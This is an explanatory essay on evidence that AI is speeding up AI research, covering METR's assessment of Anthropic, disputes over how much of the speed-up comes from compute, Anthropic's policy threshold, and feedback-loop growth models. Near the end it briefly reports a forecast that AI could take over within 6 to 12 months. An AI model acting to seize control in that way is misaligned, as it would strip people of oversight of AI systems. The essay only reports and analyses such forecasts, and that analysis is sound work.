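Researchers could test an AI's skill at choosing experiments by giving it and human experts the same open-ended research tasks and comparing how much computing power each uses to reach an equally good result. If the AI started a quarter as efficient as the experts and its efficiency doubled every three months, it would match them after six months and be twice as efficient after nine.

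In a steady trend like this, AI could pass human ability at a research skill without any sudden change. An AI that needed half as much computing power to reach the same answer would also ease the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe, because the same computers could do twice as much work.

A company also has to choose which problems to work on, a skill that is harder to test. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses 92 pairs of safety research proposals. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those choices at most 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

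### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

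METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

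It isn't clear whether the graph shows a jump or a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. The unreleased models that METR included don't fit that pattern. But dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

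Even a clear jump would not have to come from feedback, since a new method can speed up progress whether people or AI discovered it. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research rather than to help from earlier models. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, had found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

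METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It was confident that the computing power used for training had not started growing faster. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

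Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The redactions are no reason to think METR was wrong, but METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

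The estimate of AI's share has already met a serious objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In one of the models he uses, software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{computing power for experiments})^{0.45}.$$

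If AI multiplied research labour by four and the company also bought four times as much computing power for experiments, progress would be four times as fast, with a factor of 2.1 coming from the extra labour and a factor of 1.9 from the extra computing power. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50 percent. If he is right, much of the speed-up came from increased spending and would end if spending stopped growing.

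### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

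*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

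In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could meet the threshold based on a forecast. Later that week, Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

This threshold has a different purpose from the one in critical-mass arguments. A company can sensibly take more precautions when progress is twice as fast, but two is not a critical value in any of the growth models. Progress can be twice as fast even when the multiplication factor is well below 1.

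### Why faster progress need not compound

Suppose people in a laboratory find 100 improvements per round, and each improvement from the previous round leads to $m$ more of similar size. The table shows the total for each round, starting when AI begins to help.

| Round | Improvements if $m=0.5$ | Improvements if $m=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 210 |
| 3 | 175 | 331 |
| 4 | 188 | 464 |
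| 5 | 194 | 611 |

With a factor of 0.5, the laboratory levels off at 200 improvements per round, twice its rate without feedback. With a factor of 1.1, it passes 200 in the second round and keeps accelerating. Someone who measured progress only once and found that it had doubled could not tell whether the laboratory was subcritical and had leveled off or supercritical and had just started.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combine METR's estimates of the acceleration and AI's share of it, and conclude that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In a laboratory that has settled down, the speed-up is $1/(1-m)$, so 1.7 would correspond to a factor $m$ of about 0.4. Anthropic has probably not settled down, since its models keep changing, so 0.4 is not an estimate of its actual factor, but it does show how little feedback is needed to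 explain the speed-up.

Repeated measurements would be more informative. If the factor rose slowly, progress would accelerate noticeably before the factor reached 1, much as the readings from Fermi's foil rose before his pile became critical. An acceleration like the one METR found is therefore compatible both with a threshold that AI has not yet reached and with no threshold at all.

### Measurements that would detect compounding

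*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into separately measurable stages. A better model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. Improvements compound if the gain at the end of the loop is larger than the gain that started it.

To measure the first part of the loop, a company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one. After a few months, it could test how much each team's ideas improved a full-size model. The results would be much better evidence than lines of code or staff opinions. If every team had the same computing budget, the experiment would also separate the effect of a better model from that of extra computers.

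Davidson thinks recent evidence shows that better models add much more labour than he had expected. He also thinks this evidence rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. That inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right about the computing power used for experiments. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of experiments will slow progress later.

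Doubling the pace of AI progress may require a very large gain in research labour. Cotra notes that AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computing power. If each used to contribute half and only algorithms speed up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Research on algorithms needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine times. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

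Companies also have to measure the resources that progress requires, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra argues that AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so she raises her estimate of the present labour gain to about ten times. A company could record how much human work, AI work and experimental computing power it takes to make training, say, 10 percent more efficient, and then how much the next 10 percent takes. Both Burtsev's reproduction number and Cunningham and colleagues' condition depend on how quickly these resource requirements rise.

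The effort needed for further progress can also fall for a while. Davidson gives the example of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts and recently made progress easier. He notes that if AI deserves less credit for the acceleration, research effort has become more productive than it seemed. That would strengthen the last stage of the loop, but only while the easy gains lasted.

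Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. When models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, a large gain in ability may barely change the score, so progress can appear to slow down just as it speeds up.

The length of each round also matters, because the same factor produces much faster growth when rounds are short. A useful measure would be the time between researchers' first use of a model and their first use of a successor it helped improve. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its effects appearing in later models. If so, some of the progress in 2026 reflects help from older, weaker models, and the effects of the newest ones have yet to appear.

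### Gradual acceleration or a sharp change

Sceptics think little of this evidence needs a threshold to explain it. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expects AI to keep improving and says "maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't". Anthropic, by contrast, thinks the most likely path is one where AI does most of the work, people still set directions, and efficiency gains compound. But it has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so speeding up one part of the work may only move the bottleneck to another.

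Lifland and colleagues expect a much sharper change. They all forecast that AI will probably reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that level, a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year under a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds.

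A sharp change of this kind can begin smoothly, because a smooth increase can still be fast. Christiano argued in 2018 that AI developers would find crude versions of each ability before better ones, which is compatible with his current view that very rapid progress will come very soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

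Davidson now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he used to. He is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power, and thinks it "still could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.
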